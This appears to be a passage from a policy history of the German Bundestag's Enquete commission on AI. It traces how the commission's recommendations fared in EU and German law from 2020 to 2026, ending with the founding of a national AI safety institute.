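Neither side in the dispute over risk rules had a good way to regulate a model without a fixed purpose, even though a flaw in such a model can pass into every product built on it. Sectoral authorities cannot supervise the model until somebody uses it in their sector, and a list of risky uses does not cover it until somebody chooses a use on the list.

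Few lawmakers expected this. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no separate rules for such models either, and the EU institutions added them during the negotiations. In 2023 a Bundestag committee report recorded the point that generative AI had entered many people's everyday lives only in the preceding months, after both the original proposal and the Council's agreement of December 2022. But there had been earlier signs. OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a few examples, in May 2020, five months before the Enquete commission reported.

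The forecast was out of date within six years, a short time for a report meant to guide legislation. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These systems are still uneven, and people disagree about what would count as human-level ability, but "nowhere near" no longer describes them. The commission's decision to concentrate on real applications was sensible, but it could easily have added a chapter on what lawmakers should do if the forecast turned out wrong.

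### The German implementing law

The AI Act applies directly, but each member state has to name the authorities that enforce it. Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records a motion in which the Greens praised the Act as a pioneering legal framework and called for faster implementation. The report is dated 10 June 2026, the day before the plenary was due to decide on the government's own bill, Drucksache 21/4594.

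Hausding (2026) announced in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* that the debate and vote on that bill would take place on 11 June. The CDU/CSU and SPD, again in coalition, had enough seats to pass it if their members voted together.

The government's bill would make the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy and other networks, the main supervisor of AI. Authorities that already monitor regulated products would keep their responsibilities, and the financial regulator BaFin would supervise AI used in financial services. An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur would handle sensitive areas such as policing and migration. The agency would also set up a regulatory sandbox and advise companies.

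This arrangement follows the Enquete commission's advice wherever a sectoral authority exists. No such authority covers hiring, so the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise software that ranks applicants, although it has no particular experience with recruitment.

Employers and software providers now have more time to prepare. The high-risk duties for recruitment and the other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. The EU's amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

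## What German governments did with the recommendations

The Enquete commission had little influence on the EU's AI law, but Germany could settle many of the matters in the report on its own. In 2020, the industry association Bitkom called the report a lasting work of reference, while opposition politicians feared that the government would not act on it. They later said that it had not.

### Who praised the report and who complained

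Bitkom had a stake in the report because one of its managers, Susanne Dehmel, had sat on the commission. It praised the report as a work of reference but did not accept all of its advice. In the same statement, Bitkom said that demands for a separate AI law went completely in the wrong direction and that Germany should stop treating the sparing use of data as an ideal.

When the Bundestag debated the commission's interim results on 20 December 2019, Bitkom (2019) wanted the government to start work on them the next day. It singled out the proposals for a national register of patient care and for reimbursement of new medical technology during a test phase.

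The Greens gave their warning in March 2020, in a minor interpellation (written questions that the government must answer). In *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, Christmann, Gehring and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, the government had never taken up the advice of the earlier Enquete commission on the internet, which in their view partly explained years of standstill in digital policy. As an opposition party, the Greens had an obvious interest in portraying the government as slow. Anna Christmann had also chaired the AI commission's health group, and ten of the 30 questions each address one of that group's ten recommendations.

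Die Linke made the later complaint, about AI in federal agencies, in 2023 and 2024. Its questioners included Anke Domscheit-Berg, who had chaired the commission's group on the state, and Petra Sitte, another former member. They too were defending their own work, but they also knew the report's recommendations better than most.

### The government's reply and the strategy update

The German government (Bundesregierung) answered the Greens in April 2020 in *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020). It dealt with the first 25 questions together and declined to comment on any of the recommendations. It said that it did not base its actions on provisional reports or assess them in public, because doing so would pre-empt the final report, the Bundestag's debate on it, and the government's own update of its 2018 AI strategy.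 It added that all available reports and recommendations would feed into that update.

This position is reasonable on procedure, but it is hard to reconcile with the timetable in the same reply. The government planned to finish the update in the first half of 2020, and the commission's report was not due until after the summer. On that plan, the interim results were too provisional for the update and the final ones would come too late. The government also wanted to wait for the final report before discussing the Enquete Commission's specific results with the European Commission, whose consultation on its White Paper closed in June.

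The cabinet adopted the update late, on 2 December 2020, five weeks after the commission had reported. Bitkom (2020) complained the same day that the update lacked clear priorities and that its many projects had no targets for measuring success.

In May 2021 the government told the Bundestag's research committee that it had "already" taken the commission's recommendations into account in the update of its AI strategy. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), which records the statement, names no recommendation that changed the strategy. The government did name the results of seven expert forums, on subjects such as mobility, health and climate protection, as one basis for the update.

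The government's claim could still be true. Five weeks is a short time for several ministries to work through 800 pages, but officials had had the results of three project groups for almost a year and short versions of the other three since September. The commission had also called for far more research funding, and the update raised planned federal spending on AI up to 2025 from 3 to 5 billion euros. However, the commission cannot take credit for this increase, the largest sum in the update, because the coalition's leaders had agreed on it on 3 June 2020 as part of the pandemic economic package.

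The money was slow to reach projects. The Greens told the committee that the government had spent only 137 million euros in 2020 and would need 35 years to spend the 5 billion at that pace. The government replied that programmes usually pay out about a tenth of their total in the first year. It said that by May 2023 it had made an additional 3.5 billion euros available, spent 1.28 billion and committed another 1.5 billion.

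The commission's proposal for a central AI body had less success. In May 2021 the ministries for research, economic affairs and labour still shared the lead on AI, and the CDU/CSU warned in the committee that the ministries must not work in different directions.

### What the Bundestag did with the report

The plenary debated the final report in early November 2020. According to the Bundestag's minutes, Kolbe spoke first, followed by Peter Felser of the AfD, another member of the commission. The report was on the agenda as a briefing (*Unterrichtung*), which members discuss without voting on its contents, so the recommendations did not become a position of the Bundestag. Anyone who wanted a vote on them had to put them into a motion.

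The FDP's April 2021 motion on AI had 18 demands, at least four of which repeat recommendations of the commission's project groups in nearly the same words. One of these is for clear rules in competition law on the conduct of dominant platforms, and more legal certainty for companies that cooperate in the digital economy. The others concern AI training, support for start-ups, and anonymised public data in machine-readable form.

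The research committee recommended rejecting the motion. Every group except the FDP supported rejection. Four of the six members who reported on the motion (Christmann, Sitte, René Röspel of the SPD and Mario Brandenburg of the FDP) had belonged to the commission.

The parties that did not support the motion may still have agreed with the recommendations. Governing parties in Germany rarely vote for opposition motions, and the SPD argued that the government was already meeting several of the demands. It had a point on competition law, since a reform with special rules for the largest platforms had come into force in January 2021. The Greens objected that the motion neglected Europe and that it proposed separate German regulation. Still, the episode shows that the commission's backing did little to win other parties' support for a recommendation once one party had adopted it.

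Some members did cite the commission in the same meeting. The SPD was pleased that the strategy now stressed benefits for people, the climate and the common good, which the commission had debated intensively. The Greens referred to its advice on supporting women in education and asked what the government was doing about this in universities. The government reported that women held 25 of the 45 AI professorships created and filled with research ministry funding. But in June 2019, six months before the commission published its first interim results, the ministry had already announced its programme for women researching AI.

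### Laws that match the report

The clearest match in German law concerns works councils. The commission wanted them to have easy access to outside experts when an employer introduces AI. Since June 2021, the Works Council Modernisation Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Previously, the council had to show in each case that it needed one, which could lead to a long dispute with the employer. The two sides must still agree on the expert and the cost, which the employer pays.

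The law also requires employers to inform the works council when they plan to use AI. If the two sides cannot agree on training, it lets either of them call in a conciliation board, which can mediate but not impose a result. The law therefore falls short of the commission's advice on training, and it gives works councils no new say over workload.

The commission probably did not cause any of this. The government's 2018 strategy had already promised to secure co-determination when companies introduce AI, and the coalition agreement of the same year contained the plan for mediation on training. Trade unions were pressing for stronger works councils both in the SPD-run labour ministry and, through Lothar Schröder, in the commission. The report and the law probably resemble each other because the same people wanted both. The commission's work may have helped the SPD win over its coalition partner,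 but the resemblance alone is not enough to establish that.

Health data is a more complicated case. The Patient Data Protection Act of 2020 let patients voluntarily release data from their electronic patient records and revoke that release, almost exactly as the commission recommended. The cabinet approved the bill on 1 April 2020, eight days before the government told the Greens that it did not act on interim reports. If that statement was accurate, the government reached the same solution independently.

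The Health Data Use Act of 2024 then moved away from the recommendation. Data from the electronic patient record can now go to a research data centre unless the patient objects. This gives researchers larger and less selective data sets, but it is a weaker form of consent than the one the commission described.

The 2024 law is closer to the report in easing the problem of differing state rules, which had troubled the health group. One data protection authority can now take the lead for a research project that crosses state borders. The immediate reason for the reform was the planned European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health data that the European Commission had proposed in 2022.

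Germany's policy against autonomous weapons is older than the commission. The coalition agreement of March 2018 rejected them and called for their worldwide *Ächtung*, the same ambiguous word the commission later used. The next coalition kept this position in 2021. In the UN talks, Germany supported prohibiting weapons entirely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons.

Governments at the UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The agreement is progress towards what the commission wanted, but the commission's report played no visible part in the 13 years of talks that preceded it.

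### Employee data and the state's own AI

German governments have done much less about employee data. The commission's recommendations fell short of the separate law that trade unions wanted. Demands for such a law go back four decades. The coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP promised clearer rules in 2021, and its labour and interior ministries circulated a draft law in October 2024. The coalition collapsed the following month, before the cabinet had adopted the draft.

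How federal agencies handle AI is the best test of the report's influence, because former commission members asked the government about it directly. In 2023 Die Linke counted more than 80 AI applications in the federal administration. In 2024 it counted more than 100 and complained that agencies were using them without applying the risk classes that the Enquete commission, the Data Ethics Commission and Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-backed expert network, had recommended.

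The government did not dispute the charge. In May 2023 it said that its test phase, which was supposed to produce suitable models for classifying risk, was "ongoing", and pointed to voluntary guidelines for the labour and social administration. In July 2024, in reply to questioners who had expressly asked it not to refer only to the AI Act, it said it was still examining what the Act's risk classes meant for federal agencies (Bundesregierung 2024). It listed agencies' answers about their own risk assessments in tables but offered no common model.

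The omission looks less serious for many of the listed applications. The Foreign Office used AI to sort citizens' emails and choose a prepared reply, the patent office used it to classify applications, and the medicines regulator used it to spot drug shortages early. A risk model would probably have put most of these in a low risk class. The more worrying uses are likely to be in the police and intelligence services, but the government largely refused to answer questions about them, even in classified form. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those services assessed the risks properly.

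Some related work did go ahead. The interior ministry was building an advice centre for AI in the federal administration, and the centre was considering a public register of the state's AI systems. But the risk classes came from the EU, and any federal agency that now classifies its systems does so because the AI Act requires it.

### The debates of 2026

By 2026, German politicians were worrying about a kind of AI that the commission had hardly examined. The American company Anthropic had presented Mythos, a model that could quickly find weaknesses in existing software, and this set off a public debate about attacks on Germany's financial system. On 8 June the government decided to create the German AI Safety and Security Institute (Pralle, Frei et al., *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026).

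The institute is to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. It is also to examine whether German laws are adequate for a crisis, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It opened in Berlin at the end of August, as announced in Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Its core consists of staff and expertise from two existing authorities, the cybersecurity office BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, according to heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026).

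The institute's powers were less clear. Pralle and colleagues described its scope as unsettled and argued for running it as a limited company, which would give it more freedom over pay. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, noted that the government had not decided how the institute would relate to other agencies or what would happen when its researchers found a serious risk.

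The Mythos debate is a much more likely reason for the institute than the Enquete report. The central body the commission had in mind was supposed to steer support for business, and the commission left most supervision to sectoral authorities. The institute's task is different: testing the most capable general models.

The Bundestag returned to the subject several times that autumn. On 25 September it held a topical debate on AI regulation at the Greens' request, for which speakers from several other groups thanked them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). In October the AfD asked the government about the risks and limits of large language models, with reference to Mythos (Bundestag, *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle*, 2026). The agenda for 13 November included a half-hour first debate on a Green motion to limit the risks of powerful AI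 systems (Hausding, *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, 2026). The Enquete report contained little on that subject that speakers could have quoted in support.

The commission's work was still relevant to debate about the state's own use of AI in 2026. That spring, Die Linke introduced a motion calling on the government to take the social risks of AI seriously, and called it highly problematic for authorities to use opaque systems in discretionary decisions. The commission had ruled out such use in its general report six years earlier, for much the same reason. The Greens added that the state should set an example with transparent systems and clear risk assessments. But the Bundestag committee's report on the motion, dated 10 June, does not mention the commission. None of the five members who wrote it had belonged to the commission, and only one had been in parliament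 before 2025.
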